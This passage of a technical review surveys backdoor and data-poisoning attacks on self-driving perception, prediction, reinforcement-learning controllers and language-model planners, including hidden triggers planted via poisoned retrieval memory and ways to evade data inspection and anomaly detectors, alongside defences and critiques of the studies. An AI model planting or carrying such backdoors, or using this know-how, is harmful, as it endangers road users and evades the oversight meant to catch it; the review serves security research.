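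The attack altered 15% of the training data to teach the detectors to shrink the bounding boxes of cars with the patch. In tests on edited KITTI images paired with the original LiDAR data, it worked 95.28% of the time on MVX-Net, 90.54% on Focals Conv-F and 92.44% on EPNet. The LiDAR data still showed full-sized cars, so correct data from one sensor didn't protect the combined result.

The success of ordinary camera triggers depends on how a detector combines its sensors. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues tried three earlier triggers on Focals Conv-F, and none succeeded more than 8% of the time. On EPNet, two of the three succeeded more than 92% of the time, and one of them did better than the new attack. EPNet blends the features of neighbouring pixels for each LiDAR point, so it picks up more of a trigger patch. On MVX-Net, the earlier triggers succeeded between 39% and 49% of the time,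 but mostly because the detector had learned to shrink bounding boxes even without a trigger, which a buyer would notice in normal testing.

### Poisoned data with correct labels

The attacks on detectors described so far involve false labels. If an attacker deletes the box of a clearly visible car, anyone who checks the training data can see that the box is missing. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, so a reviewer who compares the labels with the training scans finds no mistakes. The attacker adds a trigger to cars that are labelled as cars, and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a car. Later, the attacker puts the trigger on a pedestrian, and the detector reports a car.

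Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, present the first attack of this kind on standard LiDAR detectors. They compare it with earlier ones by their labels and goals:

| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Object on a car roof | Altered | Car disappears |
| BadLiDet | Small cluster of points | Altered | Object disappears or its box changes |
| *BadFusion* | Patch in the camera image | Altered | Box shrinks or disappears |
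| *MOBA* | Reflective sign | Altered | Box shrinks or disappears |
| *MIRAGE* | Sphere of points | Correct | Pedestrian or cyclist becomes a car |

The division in the table is not strict, because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built a version that left the boxes of all real cars in place. They attached the trigger to fake cars, which are clusters of points that look like a car to the network but not to a person, and gave the fakes no boxes. When 50 people looked for vehicles in such scans, only 13.5% of their observations identified the fakes. The labels would therefore look correct to a reviewer, yet the attack still hid the real sedan with the cargo bag in 94% of scans. However, inserting the fakes requires detailed editing of the training scans.

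Parsons and Li also list all five attacks as black-box, meaning the attacker doesn't know how the detector is built. But the 2022 roof attack assumes the attacker knows the detector's architecture. *MIRAGE* describes its attacker both as someone who can insert altered scans into the training set and as someone who only leaves an object where a data-collection car will drive past. The experiment is closer to the first description, since the trigger was added digitally and its shape was tuned on 600 KITTI scans that included the altered ones. Someone leaving an object by the road wouldn't have those scans in advance.

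Parsons and Li altered only 16 of the 3,260 training scans, or 0.5%. They then added the trigger to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in test scans and ran PointPillars on them. It detected a car in place of 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists, an average of 73%. In another 26% of cases on average, it detected neither the person nor a car. For comparison, they trained a second detector with a sphere of randomly placed points as the trigger. This detector mistook people for cars only 42% of the time, but it missed the original pedestrian or cyclist in every case.

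Tuning the trigger therefore made the detector more likely to label pedestrians as cars, but no more likely to lose them. It's also unclear how much of the loss the backdoor causes, because both detectors were trained on altered data. An untampered detector might also lose a pedestrian surrounded by 1,000 extra points. On normal scans, the backdoored detector's accuracy was 6.1 points below the original's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Parsons and Li blame the extra round of training, because accuracy fell by 7.7 points with the random sphere. That is plausible with only 16 altered scans, but an extra round of training on clean data would have tested it directly.

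On SECOND, the attack needed more altered data (10%), a larger trigger and a looser definition of success. Even then, the tuned trigger made the detector report people as cars only 47.5% of the time, less often than the random sphere did (56.5%). When Parsons and Li counted only cars reported with a confidence of at least 0.5, the tuned trigger succeeded more often than the random sphere (25.5% against 8.0%). They suggest that SECOND is harder to fool because it uses the vertical arrangement of points, whereas PointPillars compresses each column into a single cell.

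*MIRAGE* does not test its trigger physically, and a real object could not easily reproduce it. The attack adds 1,000 points at every distance. With the pulse spacing assumed earlier, a solid sphere of the same size (1 m in radius) would return about 1,300 points at 10 m but 80 at 40 m, all from the side facing the sensor. Parsons and Li propose building the trigger from small reflectors on thin dark struts, which would return fewer points than a solid sphere.

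### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

All these detector studies score bounding boxes on individual scans. Even when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues drove towards a real car, they measured whether the detector found it, not whether a self-driving system would have braked. In a modular stack, a wrong box can lead to a wrong manoeuvre, but the danger depends on the kind of error.

When a detector shrinks an object's box, the planner still registers an obstacle. *BadFusion* trained detectors to shrink boxes by 75%. If every dimension shrinks by that much and the centre of the box stays in place, the rear of a car 4 m long appears 1.5 m further away than it is. This could cause a collision in a car park or a slow queue, but the error matters less when the approaching car starts braking 40 m away. A pedestrian labelled as a car is also still an obstacle, although the system might mispredict their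 movement. *MIRAGE* also sometimes produced false cars elsewhere in the scene, and Kim and Kaur warn that a false object could cause emergency braking and injure passengers.

A missing box is the most serious error, but its effect depends on what happens over several scans. A car moving at 36 km/h takes 2.5 seconds to go from 30 m to 5 m behind a stopped car. A LiDAR that makes ten sweeps a second would scan the stopped car 25 times on the way, and at a miss rate of 96% the detector would find it once on average. Driving systems usually have a tracker, which links detections from one scan to the next. A tracker that needs several detections in a row would discard a single one. But a tracker that had already picked up the stopped car from further away might keep the track long enough for the moving car to brake.

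## Movements of other vehicles as triggers for prediction and planning

A behavioural trigger is a movement by another road user that the attacker has chosen, such as overtaking and then braking, and the backdoor responds to it. Unlike traffic cones, mud or reflective signs, this kind of trigger adds no object to the scene. A self-driving car has to track the movements of other road users, so it can't simply ignore the information that carries the trigger.

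### From past positions to a planned path

In a modular stack, the prediction model predicts the future positions of nearby road users from their recent positions, usually with a map of the lanes. On nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, the model uses 2 seconds of movement to predict the next 6 seconds. Many models output several possible paths for each vehicle.

The planner then looks for a path that stays clear of the predicted ones. It can carry on alongside a car in the next lane if the model predicts that the car will stay there, but it brakes or moves over if the model predicts a cut-in. A backdoor could cause a needless swerve by making the model predict a cut-in that never happens, or a collision by making it miss a real one. A single bad forecast may do little harm because the system keeps making new ones. But a behavioural trigger can corrupt a series of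 forecasts, because a movement stays in a 2-second history for 2 seconds after it ends.

Researchers measure forecasts in metres. If ŷₜ is the predicted position at step t, yₜ is the real one and T is the last step, then

average error = (1/T) Σ |ŷₜ − yₜ|

final error = |ŷ_T − y_T|

If the gap grows steadily to 4 m, for example, the final error is 4 m and the average error is about 2 m.

### Which movements a model learns

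Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, compared several kinds of trigger on one model, Autobot, using nuScenes. One car performs the trigger, and the model then mispredicts a different car, which it expects to brake or curve to the right. They sorted the triggers into four classes:

- spatial, where a car is in a particular place
- temporal, where a car changes speed in a particular way
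- behavioural, where two cars move in step (a narrower use of the word than the usual one)
- composite, which combines place and movement

The table shows average errors when the attacker alters 30% of the training scenarios to make the model forecast braking. The attack works if the forecast's distance from the attacker's path is small, and it is hard to notice if the error on normal data is close to the clean model's 3.5 m.

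| Trigger | Distance from attacker's path | Error on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | About 8.4 m | 3.5 m |
| Car 25 m ahead or behind | About 3.4 m | 3.9 m |
| Car brakes | 4.1 m | 5.2 m |
| Car slows, speeds up and slows again | 2.9 m | 3.8 m |
| Two cars move in step | 2.4 m | Within 0.05 m of clean (at 10% altered) |

The spatial trigger made normal forecasts worse because ordinary cars often drive 25 m ahead of another car that doesn't brake, and the model can't distinguish these scenes from the attacker's. Simple braking did worst on both measures. Moving in step worked best but needs two drivers, so Messaoud and colleagues concentrated on the composite trigger, which one driver can perform.

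With 5% of the scenarios altered, a composite braking trigger increased the average distance between the forecast and the car's real path from 3.5 m to 6.7 m, and the final distance from 8.1 m to 16.4 m. When the attacker aimed for a curve instead, the average rose only to 4.6 m. The trigger car can even be behind the car whose path the model mispredicts, where it should have little influence on that car's movements.

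Messaoud and colleagues also tested defences. Checking whether paths leave the road helped against the curve, because the share of paths that did rose from 5% to about 17% when 30% of the scenarios were altered. The check didn't help against braking, which keeps the car on the road. Hiding three-quarters of the other vehicles during training weakened the backdoor when 10% of the scenarios were altered, but much less at 30%.

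The most promising defence that Messaoud and colleagues tested was to sort the recorded future paths into clusters and inspect a few from each. With 5% of the paths altered, inspecting fewer than 200 gave a 99% chance of seeing at least one altered path. Random inspection needs only 90, because the chance of missing every altered path in n random draws is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 90. In a revised version (2024), they conclude that none of these defences beats manual inspection of random samples.

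### Making the altered data look natural

Inspecting the training data only works if the altered paths look wrong. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an attack designed to make them look natural. The trigger is a small change in the past path of the car nearest the ego vehicle, within the limits of what a real car can do. The false future path might turn towards the ego vehicle, which would look odd on a straight road, so the attacker bends the lanes on the map until the path follows the road. The attacker chooses bends that push the model's training in the same direction as the trigger would, so the trigger doesn't appear openly in the training data.

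The usual success rates count right and wrong labels, but a forecast's error is a matter of degree. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues therefore redefined the rates by comparing the errors of the backdoored model and a clean model on each sample. With the trigger present, the attack succeeds if the backdoored model's error is more than 1 m larger. One metre is the space on each side of a 1.7 m-wide car in the middle of a 3.7 m lane. Without the trigger, a forecast counts as unharmed if the backdoored model's error is less than 0.5 m larger.

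The experiments altered 5% of the training samples for six models, two on nuScenes and four on Argoverse, which requires 3-second forecasts. For PGP, a nuScenes model, the average error was 0.94 m before the attack. The backdoored version's error was 1.06 m without the trigger and 2.67 m with it, and the attack succeeded on 74% of samples. For HiVT on Argoverse, the average error rose from 0.66 m to 0.75 m without the trigger and 3.67 m with it, and the attack succeeded on 91% of samples. Limiting the influence of unusual samples during training reduced this success rate only to 89%.

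Comparing both models on the same triggered samples is a good control. But the success rate ignores the direction of the error, so a forecast that wrongly moves a car away from the ego vehicle counts the same as one that moves it closer. It also counts errors caused by a general loss of accuracy. In one test on the TNT model, the average error without any trigger rose from 0.95 m to 2.09 m, already more than the 1 m that defines success. The reported success rate of 88% must therefore include many samples on which the model had become less accurate in general.

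The 16 success rates reported for one, two, three and four attacking cars are identical to those reported for poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. At least one of these sets is probably a mistake, so it is unclear whether adding attacking cars makes the attack more successful.

Neither preprint connects its prediction model to a planner. Both report prediction errors as distances on recorded data, but a 3 m error may matter far more beside the ego vehicle than on the far side of a junction.

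### A manoeuvre written as a formula

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), by Chen, Feng and colleagues, goes from movement to steering in closed loop. Its triggers involve two cars, and specifying every position of both by hand would be slow. The attacker instead writes a formula in temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true and when. With times and places invented for illustration, a formula for two cars passing the ego vehicle together could be

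Φ = F[8,10] (car 1 is in L) ∧ F[8,10] (car 2 is in R)

F[8,10] means "at some moment between 8 and 10 seconds", ∧ means "and", and L and R are small squares ahead of the ego vehicle in the lanes to its left and right. The first car must reach the left square and the second car must reach the right square, each at some moment in those two seconds. They don't have to arrive at the same instant, so the length of the interval determines how closely they must coordinate. Other operators can require a car to stay in an area or keep out of it.

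Software scores each attempt as positive if the cars satisfy the formula and negative if they don't. In the standard scoring rules, "and" takes the lower of the two scores, so one car's good position can't compensate for the other's bad one. The cars follow simple driving rules for keeping to a lane, overtaking and braking. If an attempt fails, the software randomly changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again until the score is positive.

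Chen and colleagues then altered the recordings so that the ego vehicle suddenly turned left or braked after the trigger manoeuvre and received a high reward for it. Agents trained on these recordings also reacted to similar traffic, such as a single passing car. To prevent this, the researchers added an equal number of recordings in which the ego vehicle drove correctly after similar manoeuvres that were not the trigger. Backdoored agents trained without these additions failed 78% to 100% of test runs with such manoeuvres, compared with 0% to 13% for those trained with them.

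All five driving agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards instead of trying out new actions. Chen and colleagues altered 10% of the training data and ran each agent 100 times per setting in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The trigger was two cars passing together, and the target behaviour was a sudden left turn. The table shows how often the backdoored agents failed to reach their destination, first without the trigger and then with it.

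| Agent | How it learns | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Copies recorded actions | 33% → 90% | 45% → 71% | 35% → 31% |
| BCQ | Seeks reward but stays close to recorded actions | 0% → 69% | 28% → 83% | 37% → 78% |
| COptiDICE | Gives more weight to experience with high reward | 0% → 100% | 15% → 100% | 33% → 100% |
| BC-safe | Copies only low-cost runs | 35% → 92% | 48% → 73% | 36% → 71% |
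| CDT | Predicts actions for a chosen reward and cost limit | 15% → 73% | 32% → 69% | 34% → 65% |

COptiDICE failed every run with the trigger, but on the hard map BC failed no more often with the trigger than without it. BC-safe's training rule was meant to exclude dangerous driving, but it accepted the altered recordings because they were short and had low costs. More complicated triggers were less reliable. When one car braked ahead on the left while the other overtook, COptiDICE failed 90%, 73% and 56% of runs on the three maps. Smoothing the recorded actions before training cut failures caused by sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but had no effect on failures caused by the left turn.

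Chen and colleagues didn't run a clean agent with the trigger cars present. This matters because difficult traffic alone can make a clean policy fail. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two end-to-end driving models did much worse when nearby cars drove adversarially. The near-miss tests partly make up for this missing comparison, because the agent rarely failed in similar traffic. Some of the other numbers are less reliable. The results for the medium and hard maps are swapped between tables, and the results for one passing car on these maps are identical to those for two.

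The agents built by Chen and colleagues receive a list of numbers rather than camera images or raw LiDAR data, although the researchers call them end-to-end. The list gives the ego vehicle's own motion, its route and the distances to its surroundings, but apparently not the other cars' speeds or earlier positions. This may explain why the researchers couldn't make speed part of the trigger. They wanted the backdoor to respond only to cars passing at 60 mph, but it responded at anything from 25 to 80 mph. For most of these agents, the trigger may be an arrangement of cars at one moment rather than their movement.

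A policy with memory can learn a trigger made of movements in a particular order. *Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) describes an earlier attack on such a policy that uses a single car. In one trigger, the attacker's car moves in front of the ego vehicle at 25 m/s, then moves back out and slows to 20 m/s. In simulation, the ego vehicle crashed within a set time in more than 98.5% of triggered runs, but the attacker controlled the whole training process.

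### Are movements the most practical triggers?

Chen and colleagues argue that movements are more practical than visual triggers, which can fail when the light or viewing angle changes. The attacker also has no object to plant or remove, and can choose a single victim. But the attacker has to be beside the victim at the right time, in front of its cameras, with a second driver if the trigger needs two cars, whereas someone who leaves a cone at the roadside can be far away when it activates the backdoor. Yu and Liu's attack is even designed to crash the ego vehicle into the attacker's car or another one nearby.

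Instead of a backdoor, an attacker who can stay close to the victim can use adversarial examples, which require no access to the victim's training. In *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a car with a screen on its back drives ahead of the victim and changes the picture according to how the victim responds. In closed-loop simulation, the attack diverted camera-based end-to-end driving models to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. However, the screen is more conspicuous than an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, and preparing the pictures requires access to the victim's model or a similar one.

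A trigger movement has to look ordinary to go unnoticed, so other drivers will sometimes make it by chance. Chen and colleagues searched recordings of American traffic for one of their triggers, two cars passing another together, and found it in 0.13% of passes, or about one in 770. If other cars pass a test vehicle once a minute, it would encounter this trigger about every 13 hours, and a fleet of 50 would encounter it about 30 times in an eight-hour day. Their rarest trigger, one car braking while another overtakes, was half as common (0.065%) but also the least effective.

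It's also unclear how reliably people could perform these manoeuvres. Software drove the trigger cars in both closed-loop studies. Yu and Liu's example requires the attacker to be within 0.5 m/s of each chosen speed, which is difficult while changing lanes in traffic. The two-car trigger works over a much wider range of speeds, which makes it easier to perform but also easier for other drivers to set off by accident. Other cars could also block a human attacker's manoeuvre, and the victim might slow down when someone pulls in front of it.

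## Backdoors in controllers that smooth traffic

Dense traffic can jam without an accident or a bottleneck. In an experiment that Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published in 2008, drivers spaced evenly around a circular track tried to hold the same constant speed. Small differences in speed soon grew into stop-and-go waves, in which each car repeatedly slows, sometimes to a halt, and speeds up again. The main cause is human reaction time. When one car slows, the driver behind notices late and brakes harder to make up for the delay, and the next driver has to brake harder still. The wave travels backwards through the traffic.

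One automated car can weaken the wave by changing its speed as little as possible, which gives the drivers behind it less to react to. In a field experiment published in 2018, Raphael Stern and colleagues removed the waves with a simple hand-designed controller. Other researchers have since trained such controllers by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024) describes the ones that ran on 100 vehicles in a highway test, the largest field test of traffic-smoothing cars as of 2023. Backdoors in trained controllers seem to have appeared only in simulations of a ring road like Sugiyama's.

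### Training a car to calm a ring road

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang and colleagues simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring 230 m long. One of them was automated, and its controller chose an acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Its reward at each step was

r = [1 − S/v]⁺ + [1 − C/c]⁺

Here v is the desired speed, S is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the vehicles' speeds and v, C is the typical change in their speeds since the last step, and c is the largest change possible. The superscript ⁺ means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. The first term is high when all the traffic moves at close to the desired speed, and the second is high when no vehicle brakes or accelerates much. The reward therefore depends on all 21 vehicles, although the controller senses only two.

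Wang and colleagues switched on a clean controller after 100 seconds, when waves had already formed. The controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds, and the vehicles then moved at about 3.8 m/s (14 km/h) with gaps of about 5 m.

### A trigger made of speeds and gaps

The trigger is a particular combination of the three measurements, each within a small range. To activate it, the attacker drives directly ahead of the automated car and adjusts speed until the combination occurs. Unlike the manoeuvre that triggers Yu and Liu's backdoor, this doesn't require a lane change or a sequence of movements.

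Wang and colleagues wanted the triggers to look like ordinary data, so they measured how far each one was from the normal traffic states:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

In this formula, x is the trigger state, m is the average normal state, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. A short gap between slow cars therefore counts as less unusual than the same gap between fast ones. About 99% of normal states were within 26.98, and the centres of the two triggers were at 15.48 and 8.8. These values are probably D², because with only three measurements, D could not exceed 26.98 for 1% of the data. D² always averages 3 across the normal states, so both triggers are fairly unusual, but not unusual enough to fail the check.

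The check covers only the states, not the actions that the attacker pairs with them. In one of the triggers, a car 2.36 m behind a much slower one is instructed to accelerate. A reviewer who looked for dangerous actions would probably notice such records, even among 80,000 normal ones. The attackers added 800 trigger records to the normal ones and retrained a working controller on the mixture. Two standard detection methods, which look for unusual patterns in the network's internal activity, could not separate the trigger records from the rest.

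Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, 0.2% less than the clean controller's 469.2. These averages come from three runs with the controller active for 400 seconds in each, or 20 minutes of driving in total. A test this short could easily miss an accidental activation that happens once an hour. Wang and colleagues also didn't test states just outside the trigger range, which activated the backdoor in some of Chen and colleagues' driving agents.

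### Bringing back the jam

The first of the two target behaviours is a congestion attack, in which the automated car restarts the waves it should remove. It brakes hard when another car is close behind, then accelerates again once it has slowed down.

Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the automated car was moving at 3.99 m/s when the attacker's car slowed to 3.64 m/s, with 13.45 m between them. A clean controller would have accelerated at 0.18 m/s², but the backdoored one braked at 2.1 m/s². Five seconds later, a second trigger made it accelerate at 0.59 m/s². About 20 seconds after that, traffic waves had reappeared, and some vehicles came to a stop.

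No vehicle hits another, and each action on its own could pass for ordinary driving. The wave also moves away from the attacker, which makes the source hard to find. But the attacker's car was only 0.16 m/s slower than the usual speed on the ring, so ordinary drivers might cause a similar state by chance. Wang and colleagues give no success rate for this attack, so it's unclear how reliably the braking starts a lasting wave.

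### One second to a crash

The second target behaviour is to accelerate into the car ahead. Wang and colleagues call this an insurance attack, because in many countries the driver behind is legally at fault, so the attacker in front can claim compensation.

In one simulated crash, the automated car was moving at 3.99 m/s and the attacker's car at 2.23 m/s, with a gap of 2.17 m. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 m/s². If the attacker's speed stays constant, the automated car closes the gap at 1.76 m/s plus whatever speed it gains, so the cars touch when

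1.76t + 0.39t² = 2.17

The solution is t ≈ 1.0 s, which matches the reported crash one second after the trigger. The speed difference at impact is about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h), so this would be a low-speed collision.

A clean controller in the same scene braked at 2.98 m/s². At that rate, it would have matched the attacker's speed in 0.6 seconds and used 1.76²/(2 × 2.98) = 0.52 m of the gap. Even braking at 0.71 m/s² would have just avoided a collision. The backdoor therefore caused the crash, mostly by keeping the car from braking. The acceleration made little difference, because a car that kept its speed would still have hit the attacker after 1.2 seconds.

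The same is true of a second experiment, on a ring with two lanes and 21 vehicles in each. The automated car was moving at 3.80 m/s, 2.08 m behind the attacker, which was moving at 1.81 m/s. The backdoored controller accelerated at only 0.09 m/s² and still crashed after about a second. The clean controller braked at 0.98 m/s², which would have used 2.02 m of the 2.08 m gap if it had kept braking at that rate, so the attacker's manoeuvre was risky even for a car without a backdoor.

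Wang and colleagues designed the crash trigger to stay active as the gap shrinks. The attacker has to create the triggering state only once, because the car's own acceleration then keeps it in that state. On the single-lane ring, the attack caused a crash in all 20 runs from different random starts. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. They also tested a controller with a penalty on large network weights, to see whether overfitting had made the original vulnerable, and the attack still worked.

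A shield that enforces a minimum gap might prevent the crash, but it probably would not block the braking in the congestion attack.

### Steering traffic into the trigger state

In these experiments, software set the speed of the attacker's car at the right moment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, calculated how an attacker could bring the traffic into the trigger state from an earlier state. They say their approach follows "traffic principles", by which they mean limits on speed, distance and acceleration. Their model includes no traffic laws, such as a ban on braking without good reason.

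They treated the crash trigger as a whole region of states, where

(speed of the car ahead) + (gap) ≤ (speed of the automated car) + 0.5

with speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres. In these states, an automated car that accelerates at 0.5 m/s² should reach the car ahead within about a second. The condition is slightly too generous, because it uses at² for the extra distance instead of ½at², so some of the crashes would take a little longer.

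From this region, they worked backwards to find every state from which the attacker could reach it within a given time. This is called a backward reachable set. Calculating it requires equations for how the automated car responds, but the car's controller is a neural network. Li and colleagues therefore fitted an approximation to simulated driving. They replaced the three measurements with ten products of them, such as one speed squared times the gap, and described how these change with a linear equation:

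dz/dt = Az + Bu

Here z is the list of products, u is the acceleration of the attacker's car, and A and B are matrices fitted to the data. The solution gives the set of suitable starting states and the acceleration the attacker should choose at each moment. In one ten-second approach, the attacker slows at 0.07 m/s² (about 0.25 km/h every second) and then holds a steady speed, which other drivers would hardly notice.

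Li and colleagues picked 1,000 random starting states from inside the sets they had calculated, then applied the calculated accelerations against the actual controller in simulation. The activation rate, which is the share of runs that reached the trigger region, was more than 99%, but it doesn't measure how many runs ended in a crash. The result is good evidence that the approximation works. It doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed in ordinary traffic, because the study doesn't report how much ordinary traffic falls inside the sets.

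Some of the starting states must already have been dangerous. In one example, the approach lasted half a second and ended with the automated car at about 4 m/s, the attacker at about 2 m/s and a gap of about 2.2 m. A speed difference of 2 m/s closes only 1 m in half a second, so the cars were probably about 3 m apart at the start, well below the usual 5 m. A human attacker would need accurate, continuous measurements of both speeds and the gap to follow the calculated accelerations.

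Li and colleagues suggest that a defender could use the same calculation to keep the car out of every state from which an attacker can reach the trigger, but the defender would have to know the trigger first.

A defence from the same research group has a similar weakness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems*, add random noise to the measurements many times and average the controller's outputs. If the trigger range is narrow, most of the noisy copies fall outside it, so the normal response dominates the average. They report that this neutralised every crash trigger they tried on the same simulated ring, and that the controller still removed the waves. But they tuned the amount of noise on triggers generated in the same way as the attack, so the defence might not work as well against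 triggers designed differently.

The evidence for the defence is also indirect. Wang, Li and colleagues show that the averaged controller accelerates much less in the trigger states, and infer that it wouldn't crash. But accelerating less isn't enough to prevent a crash, because at the centre of their trigger the automated car is 1.9 m behind a car that is 1.6 m/s slower, and has to brake at about 0.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it.

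### Cruise control, platoons and traffic signals

There has been little later work on backdoors in traffic control. The 2024 review *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* found few poisoning attacks on autonomous vehicle systems and no known incidents outside research.

The closest later study involves cruise control without a neural network. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) attacks two classical kinds of controller, PID and LQR, which multiply a few measurements by fixed numbers called gains. Engineers can derive these gains from recorded drives, and an attacker who alters the recordings can produce gains that amplify one particular rhythm of speed changes. The attacker then speeds up and slows down in that rhythm, about once every 11 seconds in one example. An ordinary car behind the attacker copies the pattern, and the backdoored car, third in line, overreacts until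 it hits the ordinary car, leaving the attacker's car undamaged. Small changes in speed grow from one car to the next, as in a stop-and-go wave.

In a driving simulator at highway speeds, the share of runs that ended in a crash depended on how hard the attacker accelerated and braked:

| Controller | Attacker's limit 0.5–3 m/s² | Attacker's limit 3.5–5 m/s² | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 33% | 100% | 0% |
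| LQR | 78% | 100% | 0% |

The attacks that always worked would be easy to notice, because at 5 m/s² and one cycle every 11 seconds, the attacker's speed would swing about 33 km/h above and below its average. Burbano and colleagues also tested the attack on small robots moving at 1 m/s. Robots without the backdoor never crashed, but the backdoored robot crashed in every test in which the attacker varied its speed by at least 0.5 m/s, and in half of the tests with a variation of 0.25 m/s.

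In 30 runs with each backdoored controller, a search tool for dangerous manoeuvres found only one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. But a controller's gains are easier to inspect than a neural network, because an engineer can calculate how strongly the controller amplifies oscillations at every frequency without knowing the trigger. For the backdoored LQR cruise controller, the strongest amplification was 14.31 decibels, or about fivefold.

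Platoons are groups of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. There appears to be no published study of a backdoor in a platoon controller. Research on platoon security, such as *Reinforcement Learning-based Adversarial Attack Generation Examples in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, focuses on the risks of the communication networks the vehicles share.

In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), Zhang, Gu and colleagues describe what they call the first backdoor in a traffic signal controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller normally reduces waiting time for all vehicles at a junction, but when the attacker drives in a particular way, it takes only the attacker's waiting time into account. They report that the attack has a negligible effect on normal operation. Other drivers would mainly lose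 time, and an attacker who used the trigger sparingly might never attract attention.

Most security research on learned traffic signals is about attacks that don't require access to training. For example, *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, by Li, Zhu and Feng, uses reinforcement learning to find ways to mislead a signal controller that has not been tampered with. Learned controllers are not yet used at real junctions, according to CCAT's *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*. In that article, Stern, who now studies their security, says that they outperform the best controllers in use and that their deployment is only a matter of time.

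## Backdoors in language-model planners for cars and robots

A language-model planner receives instructions along with a description or camera image of the scene, then writes some reasoning followed by a decision. A traffic-smoothing controller, by contrast, turns a few measurements directly into an acceleration, with no readable steps in between. A car's planner might decide to change lanes, while a household robot's planner might write a list of steps, such as finding the plate, picking it up and walking to the sink. Lower-level software then carries out the decision by calculating the steering, or by locating the plate and moving the arm.

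General-purpose language models often plan poorly for cars and robots until someone fine-tunes them, or trains them further on examples of the task. In *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 chose the correct lane in 68.8% of simulated highway scenes before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards. Developers therefore have good reason to use a model that someone else has fine-tuned. An attacker can plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, then publish the model with its good test scores.

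### A phrase, a scene or a retrieved memory

Jiao and colleagues built three kinds of backdoor, which they call BALD. One is triggered by an odd phrase in the planner's input text. In the highway test, the planner should pick the lane with the longer time to collision, but in one example with the phrase, it picked a lane with 1.2 seconds over one with 4.2. The attacker has to break into the running system to insert the phrase.

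With a scene trigger, the attacker does not need to break in and only has to place something on the road, such as a grey rubbish bin. The software that describes the scene then includes the trigger in the planner's input.

The last kind of attack exploits a planner's memory. Some planners search a database for similar past situations and add the closest match to their input. The attacker adds an entry containing the trigger phrase to this database. The entry is true and sensible but describes a rare scene, such as a red Mazda with its hazard lights on. When the car meets a similar scene, the search fetches the entry and the phrase activates the backdoor. The entry, the scene and the request all look harmless on their own.

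The table shows attack success rates for single decisions. The false alarm rates show how often scenes similar to the scene trigger, such as one with a blue bin, also set off the backdoor.

| Test | Model | Phrase | Scene | Retrieved entry | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 95.1% | 100% | 13.1% |
| Simulated highway | LLaMA2 | 100% | 74.2% | 96.8% | 22.6% |
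| Simulated highway | PaLM2 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 42.0% |
| Street scenes | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 78.0% | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| Street scenes | LLaMA2 | 100% | 86.0% | 35.5% | 16.0% |
| Street scenes | PaLM2 | 100% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 2.0% |

Jiao and colleagues summarise the scene attack as succeeding more than 65% of the time, but with PaLM2 on street scenes it succeeded only 36% of the time. The rate was low because a grey bin is too ordinary for the search to retrieve the planted entry reliably. The entry was retrieved in about a third of cases, and the attack worked in all of them.

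In the street tests, GPT-4 turned recorded images into text and the researchers had it write the bin into the descriptions, so no camera had to recognise the bin. The scene backdoor made the planner worse at normal driving. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the highway was 78.0% with the backdoor, compared with 100% after fine-tuning without it. A buyer who compared these two versions would notice the difference, but would see an improvement if they compared the backdoored model only with the original GPT-3.5.

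In the household test, the backdoor was meant to make the planner put a knife on the bed. In a home simulator, the phrase and the retrieved entry caused this every time, and the scene trigger caused it in 85% of cases. But the scene trigger was any task involving the kitchen, which included six of the ten standard test tasks, so the researchers had to make a separate set of tasks to measure the planner's normal performance. Because the trigger is so common, an owner would notice the behaviour on the first day.

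### Does readable reasoning help an overseer?

Jiao and colleagues print the planner's reasoning for one of the dangerous decisions. The scene description includes roadworks, a green light for turning left and a grey bin directly in the car's path. The planner's answer begins with the claim that the scene satisfies the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". According to the answer, the usual response would be an alert or a request for human help, but speeding up slightly would let the car pass the obstacle safely and stay in its lane, so the final decision is to accelerate.

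Anyone who read this would be suspicious, because there is no such law. To reduce false alarms, the researchers trained the model on near misses, such as a blue bin or a grey mailbox, and taught it to begin by stating whether the law applied. When they trained it on near misses without this opening, the attack succeeded only 18% of the time. The training answers for near misses also name the law, to say that it doesn't apply, so a tester who showed the planner a blue bin would probably learn the trigger from its answer.

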